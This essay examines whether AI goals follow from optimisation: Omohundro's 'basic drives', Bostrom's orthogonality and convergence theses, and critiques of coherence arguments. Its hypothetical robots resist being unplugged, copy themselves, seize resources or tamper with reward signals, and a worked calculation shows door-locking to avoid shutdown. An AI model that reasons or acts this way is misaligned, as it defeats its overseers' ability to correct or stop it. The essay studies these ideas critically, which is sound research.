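# Whether AI Goals Follow from Optimisation and Design Rather than Human Motives

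## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Some researchers expect an advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to protect itself, gather resources and guard its goals, whatever task its designers give it. They expect this because staying in operation and having resources help with almost any task. They do not think that machines will come to feel fear or ambition. In the usual illustration, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that, without special precautions, a chess-playing robot will resist any attempt to turn it off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety.

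Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, explains the reasoning with a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible against good players. When people worry about safety, its builders answer that they can always unplug it. But an unplugged robot wins no more games, so the robot favours plans that keep it plugged in, even though nobody gave it a wish to live. It also resists having checkers added to its goal, because it would then play less chess. Money would buy chess books and tutors, and nothing in the scoring rule counts against robbing a bank to get it.

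An ordinary chess program searches over legal moves, and no legal move protects a power cable. The robot in the illustration needs a model of the world that includes its own plug and the person reaching for it, and it needs to choose among actions in that world. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a blog post from Utrecht University, takes Omohundro to be describing AIs of the kind that already existed. Omohundro gave some grounds for that reading in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk from March 2008, where he applied the argument to almost every "sufficiently powerful" system, including all those that speakers at the conference had discussed. However, the scope of that claim depends heavily on what counts as "sufficiently powerful".

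### Why human motives are a poor guide

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) warns against assuming that an AI would have human motives, such as the fear of death, hatred of its makers or desire to rule that films tend to give dangerous machines. People attribute motives even to objects they know are mindless, as when a driver complains that the car didn't want to start. Bostrom borrows an example from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky about old science-fiction magazine covers on which a bug-eyed alien carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist had apparently not considered why a giant bug would find her attractive. Bostrom adds that one could reasonably guess that an evolved alien cares about food, injury or its young, but an AI need not care about any of these for its own sake. Its only goal could be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, and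 he thinks such a system would be easier to build than one with human values.

One reassuring view is that if machines have no survival instinct, they may not try to survive. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador took roughly this view in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (LeCun, 2019), arguing that AI never needed to evolve and so never developed the instinct that leads to an impulse to dominate. Scientific American, which published that article, has also published the opposite view, that a machine's tendency to preserve itself follows simply from its having a purpose and is neither innate nor put in by people.

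The computer scientist Stuart Russell made the same reply to LeCun in an online exchange, which a reader reposted as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Russell described a small mathematical model of a machine rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person might switch the machine off, but the machine has a button that switches off the person. The best plan for fetching the coffee includes pressing the button, although Russell had put no hatred or survival instinct into the model. LeCun's stronger answers were about design and did not depend on whether machines have instincts. He said that once the coffee has arrived, the machine has no further reason to keep itself running, and that only a very foolish designer would leave safeguards out of its objective.

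Omohundro (2016) reports in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* that critics accused him of anthropomorphism. He replies that his argument fits in a sentence a nine-year-old can follow: if a machine's goal is to play good chess, and it can't play when it is off, it should try to stay on. This argument doesn't assume that the machine has feelings. But his vocabulary has probably not helped him, since he compares the robot to a human sociopath and calls its tendencies "drives". By a drive he means only a tendency that will be present in a system unless something explicitly counteracts it. Bostrom still finds the word misleading, because it suggests an inner urge that willpower resists. He points out that most people have good reason to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

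The idea developed over about five years. In a talk in San Francisco in September 2007, published as *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, Omohundro said to expect four drives in almost any self-improving system, towards efficiency, self-preservation, acquisition and creativity. His paper *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) followed in November and appeared in the proceedings of the First AGI Conference (for artificial general intelligence) in February 2008. Bostrom's 2012 paper kept the underlying idea and added a separate thesis about intelligence and goals. Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, considered the two together to be the only framework then available for predicting what an AI would be motivated to do. He found that both of its main theses were open to criticism, but that the criticisms were far from conclusive.

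### Goals, optimisers and expected utility

A *final goal* is something a system pursues for its own sake. An *instrumental goal* is something it pursues because that helps to achieve another goal. For the chess robot, winning games is a final goal and staying plugged in is an instrumental one, because if it could win just as many games unplugged, it would have no reason to stay plugged in. The same test applies to LeCun's remark about the coffee. The two kinds of goal are harder to separate in people, since most of them value their own survival for its own sake and also need to be alive to do anything else. Bostrom argues that an AI could have only the instrumental reason to survive.

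An *optimiser* is a system that searches among options for those that score highest on some measure. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) add that the search must happen inside the system, using a measure that the system itself represents. A bottle cap, their example, is not an optimiser. It holds water in the bottle very reliably, but its designer did the searching. They say that neural networks that classify images are generally not optimisers either. A system can therefore do well at a task without being an optimiser, so its behaviour alone does not show whether it is one.

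Omohundro uses a looser definition. In his AGI-08 talk, he calls a system intelligent if it attempts to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it, whether its builders used neural networks or theorem provers. The argument about the plug clearly covers a machine that compares plans and picks the best one, but it is less clear how far it covers a machine that only behaves as if it did so.

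The *objective* is the measure that designers specify for a system or for its training. It may be a utility function, which scores each possible outcome; a reward, which a learning system receives for what it does; or a loss, an error score that training lowers. The chess story stipulates that the robot's final goal is the objective its designers wrote. A *learned goal* is what a trained system actually pursues, which may differ from the objective its designers used to train it.

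*Architecture* means how engineers have put a system together: its parts, how it evaluates options and how it chooses actions, as distinct from what they trained it on. Omohundro sometimes uses the word for one design in particular, the rational agent of economics. That agent keeps its preferences in a utility function and its beliefs in a separate set of probabilities. It then combines the two by a rule that economists call maximising *expected utility*. To find the expected utility of an action, the agent multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, given that action, and adds up the results:

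EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here *a* is an action, *o* runs over the possible outcomes, P(o | a) is the probability of outcome *o* if the agent takes action *a*, and U(o) is the utility of that outcome. The agent takes the action with the highest total.

Suppose the robot's utility is the number of games it will still win, and someone who may unplug it is coming down the corridor. If it carries on playing, it has a 50% chance of winning 1,000 more games and a 50% chance of winning none, so the expected utility is 0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 0 = 500. If it first locks the door, it loses the time it needs to win 100 of those games, but its chance of staying on to win the other 900 rises to 95%. The expected utility is then 0.95 × 900 + 0.05 × 0 = 855, so the robot locks the door.

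These figures are invented, and the result depends on them. If the robot had only a 10% chance of being unplugged by the visitor, carrying on would be worth 900 and it would leave the door alone. The designers could also write a safeguard of LeCun's kind into the utility function, such as a penalty of 400 for locking the door. Locking it would then be worth 455, less than the 500 for carrying on. The robot chooses by the same rule in each case, while the situation or the utility function changes.

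The purest form of such an agent is AIXI, a mathematical ideal proposed by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computable environment it might be in and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could carry out the exact calculation this requires, but theorists use AIXI to study what an optimiser would do with unlimited computing power.

### Three ways to predict what an AI will pursue

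Bostrom thinks there are at least three ways to predict what an AI will do, even if its final goal is as odd as counting sand.

The most direct way to predict an AI system's behaviour is to look at its designers. If they can build a system that stably pursues the goal they set, then anyone who knows who they are and what they want can predict something about the system's behaviour before it exists. Bostrom presents this condition as a big assumption.

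A system may also inherit its motives from a person. Bostrom's example is whole brain emulation, a hypothetical technology that would copy a human brain in enough detail to run it as software. The copy of an ambitious person might well be ambitious, and might remain so after engineers had made it far more intelligent, although he cautions that the copying or the later changes could corrupt its values. A related question is whether systems that learn from human writing also inherit human motives. Some AIs could therefore have motives such as greed and fear. The claim that an AI's goals need not come from human motives is about what optimisation produces by itself, and does not rule out such motives in any particular AI.

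The remaining way requires the least knowledge of the system. Many different final goals give an agent reason to pursue the same intermediate ones, so an observer can sometimes predict those intermediate goals without knowing the final goal. Bostrom expects this to work better for more intelligent agents, which are more likely to recognise what would help them. An observer can expect the chess robot to try to stay on, but can't tell from this whether it will lock the door, copy itself to another machine or persuade the visitor to go home. Bostrom stresses that a very intelligent agent might find a method that no human had thought of.

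### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People discussing AI motives often treat three claims as one. Each needs its own argument, and a person can accept any of them while doubting the others.

One version of the claim is that a system's design, not its intelligence, fixes its final goals. Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, partly supports this. If it is right, intelligence does not determine the goal. But the thesis is about which minds are possible, and Bostrom notes that it does not make it easy in practice to give a system the goal one has in mind. Something other than intelligence may determine the goal without the designers having chosen it.

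Another claim is that having almost any goal yields certain instrumental goals. Bostrom's version, the *instrumental convergence thesis*, is only that some instrumental goals are useful for a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Omohundro also allows exceptions, which he calls "perverse", such as a system whose goal is to turn itself off. Whether the claim is true doesn't depend on where the final goal came from. A machine devoted to helping people would also have a use for electricity and computers. Someone who believes that great intelligence brings benevolence could therefore reject the claim about design and still accept the claim about instrumental goals.

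Omohundro counts efficiency among these instrumental goals. Everything a system does uses space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do useful work), so a robot that wastes less of them can win more games. He expects such systems to make every joule and every atom count towards expected utility. Bostrom similarly expects agents to value many kinds of information as a means to their goals, though an agent might not value knowledge for its own sake.

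A different claim is that a principle of efficiency or information is itself the system's goal, so that the system saves energy, predicts, or preserves what it knows as an end rather than a means. The two claims can lead to opposite behaviour. The chess robot saves electricity in order to play more chess, and it resists anyone who tries to unplug it. A robot whose final goal was to use as little electricity as possible would do best to let itself be unplugged. Efficiency is useful to both robots, so telling them apart requires looking at a robot's objective and at what training made of it.

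## Why intelligence does not fix a final goal

The chess robot and the robot that saves electricity have different goals, but they could be equally good at planning. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis generalises this. He pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, at right angles (hence "orthogonal"), and claims that more or less every point on it represents a possible agent. One such agent would be far more intelligent than any human and care only about making paperclips, an example later writers often use.

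Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, not good judgement about which ends are worth having. The orthogonality thesis could still be false under this definition, though it can look true by definition because skill at reaching goals isn't the same thing as having a particular goal. It may be impossible to acquire that much skill without also acquiring certain goals, much as few people become good pianists without caring about music. Most objections to the thesis try to show a link of this kind.

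Bostrom says "more or less" because he knows of exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal. A goal also counts as the system's own only if it connects with whatever makes the system's decisions, and this may take some processing power. Finally, an intelligent mind that can modify itself might not stay intelligent for long if it has an urgent desire to be stupid.

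### Whether beliefs can motivate

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume thought that believing an action would be good moves nobody to act unless they also have a suitable desire. If he was right, a very intelligent machine could find out what is good without coming to want it. It could, for example, learn everything about famine and still have no motive to feed anyone.

Hume's view would support the thesis, but Bostrom doesn't want to depend on it. He describes three ways the thesis could hold even if some beliefs motivate an agent by themselves. The agent might have other desires strong enough to override those beliefs. It might become extremely intelligent without acquiring those beliefs. Or its design might be so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a human belief or desire, although it still steers towards a goal.

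Bostrom also distinguishes intelligence from rationality, because some philosophers think that certain preferences are irrational in themselves. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except for those that fall on a future Tuesday, to which he is indifferent. He would rather suffer agony on a Tuesday than the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit argued that this is irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be excellent at planning.

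### Armstrong's argument

The Oxford researcher Stuart Armstrong defended a narrower version of the thesis in detail in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013). He begins by observing that highly intelligent scientists have differed widely in their morals: Darwin was humanitarian, Newton was vindictive, and the mathematician Ted Kaczynski mailed bombs to people. He treats this only as a hint, since scientists are all human.

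He then concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally. An agent that wants to be much less efficient won't stay intelligent for long, and it is hard to see how it could have become intelligent. A goal that takes five planets' worth of material to write down, or twenty years to check, would cripple any agent. He therefore excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals that are unmanageably complex. His restricted thesis is that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any of the remaining goals.

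Armstrong's argument starts with AIXI, a theoretical ideal agent that maximises whatever reward signal someone connects to it, and so would pursue any goal that a signal can measure. He sets aside the problem of measurement, which is significant because an agent that maximises a signal may do better by tampering with the signal than by, for example, making paperclips. Nobody can build AIXI, but Armstrong imagines an agent with similarly impossible resources whose task is to design an AI that could exist in our world and would pursue the same goal. If this impossible designer could succeed, then a real AI with that goal is possible.

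Anyone who denies the thesis must therefore hold that, for at least one goal, no efficient real-world algorithm could pursue it. Armstrong spells out what this would involve:

- A being with unlimited intelligence, time and resources would fail to design such an algorithm.
- A human society would fail too, even with a million years, huge resources and every reason to try.
- No pattern of reinforcement learning (training by reward) and no evolutionary pressure could produce one.
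- A rich society that badly wanted to achieve the goal for itself could not do so, because Armstrong counts a society as an algorithm.

He finds these claims extraordinary. He admits that they are largely one claim in several forms, and a sceptic need not grant that the imaginary designer would succeed. Still, it is difficult to name a goal for which all of them would be true. They would not all be true of making paperclips, for example, because a society that wanted paperclips badly enough could certainly make a great many.

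Armstrong next considers which goals designers could give an AI of human ability, assuming they could build one. If the AI had a separate utility function, they could replace it and leave everything else alone. Neural networks and people don't have this structure, so he turns to the goals that people actually have, which range from those of saints to those of serial killers. He thinks it reasonable that designers could give an AI any goal that some human has had. For stranger goals, he points out that a person with a gun to their head will work hard at almost anything. A machine could work the same way if it had a simple component that checked progress towards a goal and punished a clever component when progress was poor. The machine as a whole would then pursue that goal, at least until the clever component found a way to stop the punishment.

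Armstrong thinks the thesis is most vulnerable when applied to superhuman AI. People would reach such a machine only through some process, such as an AI repeatedly improving itself, and that process might not be able to produce every goal. In the strong form of this worry, which he calls *convergence*, all superintelligences of human origin would end up with one of a small set of goals. He replies that designers who want a particular goal would do all they could to stop the machine's goal from drifting, and convergence would require them to fail every time, even when they saw it coming. If they do fail, he sees no reason why they should all end up with the same few goals. He also repeats an online commenter's question about how good at chess a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. He admits that his reply is weaker against the more modest worry that some large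 categories of goals are out of reach.

Perhaps his best argument concerns an *Oracle*, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world. Someone could connect an Oracle to an AI of human ability whose goal is to make paperclips. The second AI would ask the Oracle what each possible action would lead to, then choose the one that led to the most paperclips. Together they would amount to a superintelligence with that goal, although a limited one if the second AI didn't think of the right questions. Anyone who denies the thesis must therefore say that nobody could build an Oracle. That is hard to believe, because predicting the results of an action seems to be the same task whatever results one wants.

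These arguments do not strictly rule out the possibility that self-improvement beyond some point might require a talent for philosophy, and that this talent might reliably lead any agent that has it to one particular goal. There is no obvious reason to expect this, but a proof of the thesis would have to exclude it. Armstrong does not claim to have proved the thesis for machines that people could build, and argues only for the weaker claim that high intelligence puts extremely little constraint on such an agent's final goal.

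### Whether a superintelligence would have to be moral

Morality is the most popular candidate for a goal that intelligence would lead every agent to adopt. If there are objective moral facts, and anyone who fully understands them wants to act on them, then a superintelligence should be good, because it should understand them better than anyone. Bostrom replies that an agent might plan superbly and still lack some faculty needed for full moral understanding. He doesn't show that such an agent is possible, only that his thesis can still be true if it is.

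Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, separates the three assumptions behind this hope: an objectively true morality exists (*moral realism*), any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what it is, and knowing it compels the agent to act on it (a strong form of *moral internalism*). He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts that it is true, but accepts that most of his own case for the thesis would fail if it were. Even then, people might not be safe. He takes from Bostrom the possibility that the true morality is to maximise pleasure, which would give a machine that followed it reason to turn all available matter, including human brains, into whatever arrangement produces the most pleasure per kilogram.

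Plenty of philosophers accept at least one of these assumptions. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, cites a 2020 survey of specialists in metaethics (the study of what morality is), in which about 65% accepted or leaned towards moral realism and about 41% towards internalism. The figures don't show how many accept both, and Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism. Many internalists hold only the weaker view that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence might be neither.

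But suppose strong internalism is right, and nobody can sincerely judge that they ought to do something without having some motivation to do it. Dung asks what this implies about a professor of moral philosophy who writes excellent papers and gives good advice, but feels no pull to behave well. Strong internalists usually accept that such a person could exist, but say that she isn't making genuine moral judgements, and that when she calls killing wrong she doesn't fully mean the word. In the same way, a superintelligence could explain well why killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips. Internalism would imply that its moral judgements were insincere, but not that it would behave morally.

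This answers the version of the objection that depends on what counts as a moral judgement. It is a weaker reply to the empirical claim that learning about morality tends to change what the learner wants. Dung discusses a suggestion of this sort from the philosopher Peter Railton, who points to cognitive deficits in psychopaths. Railton thinks that sensitivity to evidence and sensitivity to moral considerations may develop together, so that engineers could not easily remove one without damaging the other. Dung replies that being good at moral reasoning is different from caring about its conclusions. That is true, but if Railton is right, the two might usually occur together. Railton's suggestion doesn't contradict the orthogonality thesis, because it concerns what intelligent systems would normally be like, and the thesis requires only that exceptions be possible.

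### Whether a clever machine would question its goal

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the orthogonality thesis when "intelligence" means skill at reaching a given goal. They object to its role in the argument that AI could destroy humanity. That argument also requires a superintelligence that escapes human control, and they think such a machine would need general intelligence of the human kind. People with general intelligence can ask whether their goals are good, and sometimes change them. They conclude that the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses, so its conclusion doesn't follow.

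Müller and Cannon base their case on the chess robot's ability to step back from the game and notice its power supply. An adult playing against a child can step back further, and may decide to lose because the point of the game is for both of them to enjoy it. Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go. On the usual account, this machine can think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", but apparently can't think that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. They see no good reason why it could have the first thought but not the second.

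Häggström replies that the machine could consider both thoughts but would accept only the one about being turned off. To a machine that cares only about winning at Go, "negative utility" means fewer wins. If killing everyone left the number of wins unchanged, the utility of doing so would be exactly zero, and the statement that it is negative would be false. More intelligence makes an agent better at rejecting false statements. The machine could also consider swapping its goal for a different one, but the standard it has for comparing them is its present goal. A machine that wants paperclips would choose whichever goal leads to more paperclips, which will usually be the one it already has. Dung similarly argues that being able to reconsider a goal doesn't give a machine a motive to change it.

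This is a good answer to the charge that the line is arbitrary. The machine thinks about its power supply as part of working out how to win, but when it thinks about whether winning matters, it has only winning to judge by. The answer applies only to a machine whose reflection all serves one fixed goal, though, and Müller and Cannon can reasonably ask why a superintelligence would have to be like that. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors similarly once asked Häggström why a brilliant paperclip maker couldn't see that preserving ecosystems was a better goal. Häggström answered that if it switched, that would only show paperclips had never been its final goal. He now admits that this answer is a little circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible, which is part of what the two sides dispute.

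People do seem to revise their goals. Dung suggests that their real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody reasons their way out of. Or perhaps people and machines differ in this respect. The thesis can be true either way, because it requires only that an intelligent machine could keep its goal on reflection, not that every one would. Müller and Cannon give no strong reason to think such a machine is impossible.

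### Whether goals and intelligence come apart so neatly

The graph with two axes assumes that we can describe what an agent wants separately from how well it thinks. In his earlier review of the framework, Häggström tested it against moral realism, goals that refer to themselves, the messiness of human motivation, and the physicist Max Tegmark's challenge about whether a goal such as human welfare has an exact meaning in terms of fundamental physics. He recommended caution about any prediction that relies on the framework. An interview about the review, *Haggstrom on AI Motivations and Risk* (2019), also covered incoherent goals and problems with the distinction between final and instrumental goals.

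Jessica Taylor (2024), in *The Obliqueness Thesis*, objects to the graph more directly. She borrows from Yudkowsky a distinction between two forms of the orthogonality thesis. The weak form is that agents of any intelligence can exist with any goal. The strong form is that building an agent with one goal is no harder than building an agent with another, apart from any difference in how hard the goals are to compute. Taylor rejects both the strong form and the opposite view, that all goals converge on a single point as intelligence increases. She thinks the relation between intelligence and goals is oblique, meaning that goals shift as an agent becomes more intelligent, but not all to the same place.

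In Taylor's plainest examples, an animal whose brain is too simple for social life is unlikely to have the values of a social animal, and an animal that can't do mathematics won't value mathematical beauty. A harder case arises when an agent's whole picture of the world changes. The agent may have a goal that makes sense in the old picture, such as protecting free will, and then learn enough physics to doubt that anything in the new picture corresponds to free will. She compares this to finding that a house has more rooms than one thought, with different connections between them. The old floor plan won't fit without distortion, and it isn't clear that there is one correct way to distort it.

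A reader replied under the post that the weak form still holds despite her objection, because an arbitrarily intelligent agent should still be able to have any coherent goal that fits an accurate picture of reality. Taylor also says that something like a paperclip maximiser seems possible. She disagrees with Bostrom less than the name of her thesis suggests, since he defended something close to the weak form. Her objection matters more for predicting which goals intelligent agents will have. She guesses that these goals come very close to converging, at about 3 degrees on her graph, while the reader guessed 60. She says she isn't sure what quantity she is guessing, so neither number should be given much weight.

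Häggström, following a suggestion from Armstrong, describes a similar middle position. He pictures an agent's goal moving through a space of possible goals as the agent reflects. The goal could settle almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, but in only one place if the Moral Realism Tall Order is right. There might also be a limited number of places where it could settle. Designers could not then choose just any goal, but they could try to start the machine close to a good one.

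A related criticism draws on semiotics, the study of signs. A system must represent its goal, and what a representation means depends on how it relates to everything else the system represents. For a simple program that has learned to reach the yellow cheese in a video-game maze, the goal may amount to little more than moving towards yellow pixels. A superintelligence given the same goal would understand the cheese as a piece of software inside a much larger world. If somebody took the maze away, it might plan to build a new virtual maze with cheese in it. On this view, the goal has changed, and more intelligent systems will generally have more complex goals.

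Critics are right that the two systems represent the cheese differently. But for most purposes people care about what a system will bring about, and judging by their behaviour, both systems still pursue cheese. Understanding cheese better doesn't make a system pursue it less or treat people who are in the way more kindly. Critics may add that an AI that develops among human signs will probably pick up human values. That could be true without contradicting the orthogonality thesis, which is about what is possible rather than what is likely.

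### What this means for efficiency and information

Armstrong uses "intelligent" and "efficient" interchangeably to mean able to solve problems with limited knowledge and resources. In this sense every intelligent system is efficient by definition, which may be one reason people expect such systems to value efficiency. But being efficient is different from having efficiency as a goal. A machine whose goal was to burn as much coal as possible could be extremely efficient at it, and would waste no effort in finding more coal. Similarly, prediction is part of intelligence as Bostrom defines it, and good predictions need information, but a machine whose goal was to destroy every archive in the world would use its predictions to find the archives.

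If the orthogonality thesis holds, intelligence alone cannot make saving energy or preserving information a machine's final goal. Such a goal would have to come from something else, such as the designers' choice of objective or the effects of training. The thesis does allow these goals, since a machine whose only final goal is preserving information is as possible as one whose only final goal is making paperclips.

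The thesis also doesn't give any probabilities. Even if every point on the graph is possible, nothing in the arguments shows that the points are about equally likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises writers for arguing that intelligent machines with bad goals are possible and then going on as if they had shown that such machines are likely. The criticism is fair when a forecast rests on the thesis alone. Armstrong notes that particular teams with particular methods will build the first advanced AIs, and will probably aim at a narrow range of goals. For these teams, he considers the thesis mainly a warning that a machine won't have good goals just because it is intelligent.

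According to Dung, overturning the thesis would require showing that a system can't have, or can't learn, certain abilities unless it has certain final goals. He thinks reinforcement learning gives some evidence against such a dependence, because engineers can train a system to become excellent at maximising more or less any reward, including the score in a video game. He leaves open whether a system could learn to handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks from an equally wide range of rewards. If a system could become broadly competent only by valuing new information for its own sake, intelligence would require at least one particular final goal. Dung doesn't claim that any such requirement exists, and a system might equally well seek information as a means and stop when it had learned enough.

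## Whether self-improvement leads every system to maximise expected utility

The chess robot locked the door because it compared its options by expected utility. Many systems don't work this way, but Omohundro (2007) argues in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* that self-improvement makes systems converge on one architecture, the rational economic agent, whether engineers start with neural networks, evolutionary algorithms or theorem provers. If he is right, the reasoning about the door will eventually apply to any system that can understand and change itself.

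### From wasted resources to expected utility

Omohundro's argument starts from the fact that every action uses space, time, matter and free energy. He calls a flaw a "vulnerability" if it makes a system use up these resources for no benefit by the system's own standards.

His main example is an agent that prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. Suppose it starts in Palo Alto with $300 and is willing to pay the $10 that each trip costs. It drives to San Francisco, then to Berkeley, then back to Palo Alto, where it has $270 and the same reason to set off again. After ten laps it has made 30 trips, each to a city it preferred to the one it was in, and is back in Palo Alto with no money.

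No utility function over the three cities can describe this agent. San Francisco would need a higher number than Palo Alto, Berkeley a higher number than San Francisco, and Palo Alto a higher number than Berkeley, so Palo Alto's number would have to be higher than itself.

Inconsistent beliefs can also guarantee a loss. Suppose an agent thinks that each horse in a two-horse race has a 60% chance of winning. It will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the first horse wins, and 60 cents for a similar ticket on the second. A bookmaker who sells the agent both tickets collects $1.20 and pays out $1 whichever horse wins. Philosophers call such a set of bets a *Dutch book*. A *money pump* is a series of trades that guarantees a loss for an agent with inconsistent preferences.

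Competition removes these flaws only when they cause trouble in practice. Omohundro remembers a bird that mistook its reflection in a car bumper for a rival and flew at it for hours every day for a month. If the species had evolved among shiny bumpers, birds that ignored them would have had more offspring. Omohundro expects a self-improving AI to consider every possible vulnerability, including those nobody has yet exploited, and to have an incentive to remove them all "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources". He says a system with no vulnerabilities left must behave as if it maximises expected utility.

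### What the theorem proves

The last step relies on a theorem by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns preferences between lotteries, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The theorem needs four axioms:

- *Completeness*: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
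- *Independence*: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble between X and Z to the same gamble with Y in place of X.
- *Continuity*: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y for certain, and another such gamble is worse.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function exists such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The driver's preferences violate transitivity, so no such function exists for them.

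The theorem is about the pattern of an agent's preferences, and an agent could fit that pattern without calculating expected utility or storing a utility function. Omohundro argues separately that a system that expects its later versions to rewrite themselves should first make its goals explicit in a utility function, so that those versions keep serving them.

The theorem also includes nothing about losing money. To get from "wastes nothing" to "maximises expected utility", Omohundro needs to show that breaking any of the axioms exposes an agent to a loss.

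### Preferences with gaps

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, denies that anyone has shown that self-improvement leads every system to maximise expected utility. Dutch book arguments constrain an agent's beliefs but not its preferences. The complete class theorem, also often cited, mentions strategies that are worse by the agent's own standards, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Thornley traces the mistake to Omohundro's 2007 paper, which tried to show that an agent without vulnerabilities maximises expected utility and, he says, overlooked completeness and continuity.

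An agent can fail to prefer either of two options without being indifferent between them, so completeness needs an argument, even though an agent offered two things has to do something. Thornley imagines someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer the egg. If they still prefer neither, they have what he calls a *preferential gap*, and their preferences are incomplete.

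A gap seems to allow a money pump. Someone who owns the egg might swap it for the album, since they don't prefer the egg. They might then pay a dollar to swap the album back for the egg, since they don't prefer keeping the album even at that price. They would then own the egg again but have a dollar less.

However, they don't have to make both swaps. Thornley suggests a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option one has already turned down. Someone following it could take the album but would then refuse the egg minus a dollar, because they had already turned down the egg without that loss. Refusing doesn't go against their preferences, since they never preferred the egg minus a dollar to the album.

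Thornley argues that the policy works in general for an agent that knows which trades are coming, can plan ahead and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose the policy made the agent reject B, because B is worse than an option A it had turned down earlier, and then take C, which is worse than B. By transitivity, C is also worse than A. Everything available after turning down A was then worse than A, so an agent that planned ahead would have taken A.

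The philosopher Johan Gustafsson had published a stronger money pump the year before. It assumes that whether a choice is rational depends only on the options still ahead. Thornley replies that the question is what an advanced AI will do, and that an AI could keep a record of the options it has turned down. Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms all assume completeness, so they don't apply to an agent with incomplete preferences.

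Some readers objected strongly. One commenter said that coherence theorems do exist, in the loose sense of results linking sensible principles to some property of an agent, and that completeness seemed quite reasonable. They also pointed out that an extremely powerful AI could break the axioms in one trivial matter that never comes up. Thornley replied that he was attacking a weaker claim, that any agent which doesn't maximise expected utility will lose out in at least one situation, and that no theorem establishes even that.

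Thornley seems to be right about the theorems, but the commenter's point matters more for predicting behaviour, because an agent with gaps in its preferences can still have many ordinary ones. A robot that couldn't rank chess against checkers would still have reason to stay plugged in, since it needs electricity for both. A gap would change this only if the robot couldn't rank staying on against being off. Thornley later proposed roughly this kind of gap as a way to build an AI that accepts shutdown.

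### When every behaviour maximises something

The researcher Rohin Shah has a different objection, which applies even to an agent that satisfies all four axioms. The theorem does not limit what the utility function is about, so it could be about complete histories, meaning everything that happens from start to finish, including everything the agent does. For any behaviour, we can then write down a utility function that gives 1 to the history in which the agent behaves exactly that way and 0 to every other history.

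Katja Grace, in AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, restates this objection with the example of a creature that only twitches on the ground. The creature maximises a utility function that favours exactly those twitches, yet nobody would expect it to gather resources or resist being switched off. So we can't tell whether a system will do either just from knowing that it maximises expected utility.

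The objection also affects what counts as waste. AI Impacts imagines an airline boasting that it has money-pumped a passenger by selling them a round trip. The passenger ends up at home with less money, but has visited somewhere else. The driver in Omohundro's Bay Area example might likewise enjoy the drive. The example shows a loss only if the agent cares about which city it is in and how much money it has, but not about the route.

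*Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's logic but argues that it misses an important connection between satisfying the axioms and pursuing goals. Grace suggests a plausible one in AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021). An AI with anything like preferences will probably start by caring about fairly normal things, such as money, points or clicks. If it becomes more consistent, it will probably care about the same things with less internal conflict. For example, a creature that trades red balls for anything between ten and fifteen blue ones may settle on twelve, but it is unlikely to start caring about one exact sequence of trades. A more consistent AI will also pursue its goals more effectively, because it no longer undoes its own work.

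It is reasonable to guess that most self-improving systems would end up maximising expected utility, but this isn't part of the theorem. The guess relies on an assumption about the systems' initial goals.

### Whether removing every flaw is worth the cost

Bostrom thinks an agent may have little reason to correct all its incoherent beliefs. If it doesn't expect to meet a clever bookmaker, or has a general policy of not betting, it loses little by keeping them and saves the effort of working out what to change. The agent that gave each horse a 60% chance of winning, for example, can protect itself by not betting on the race.

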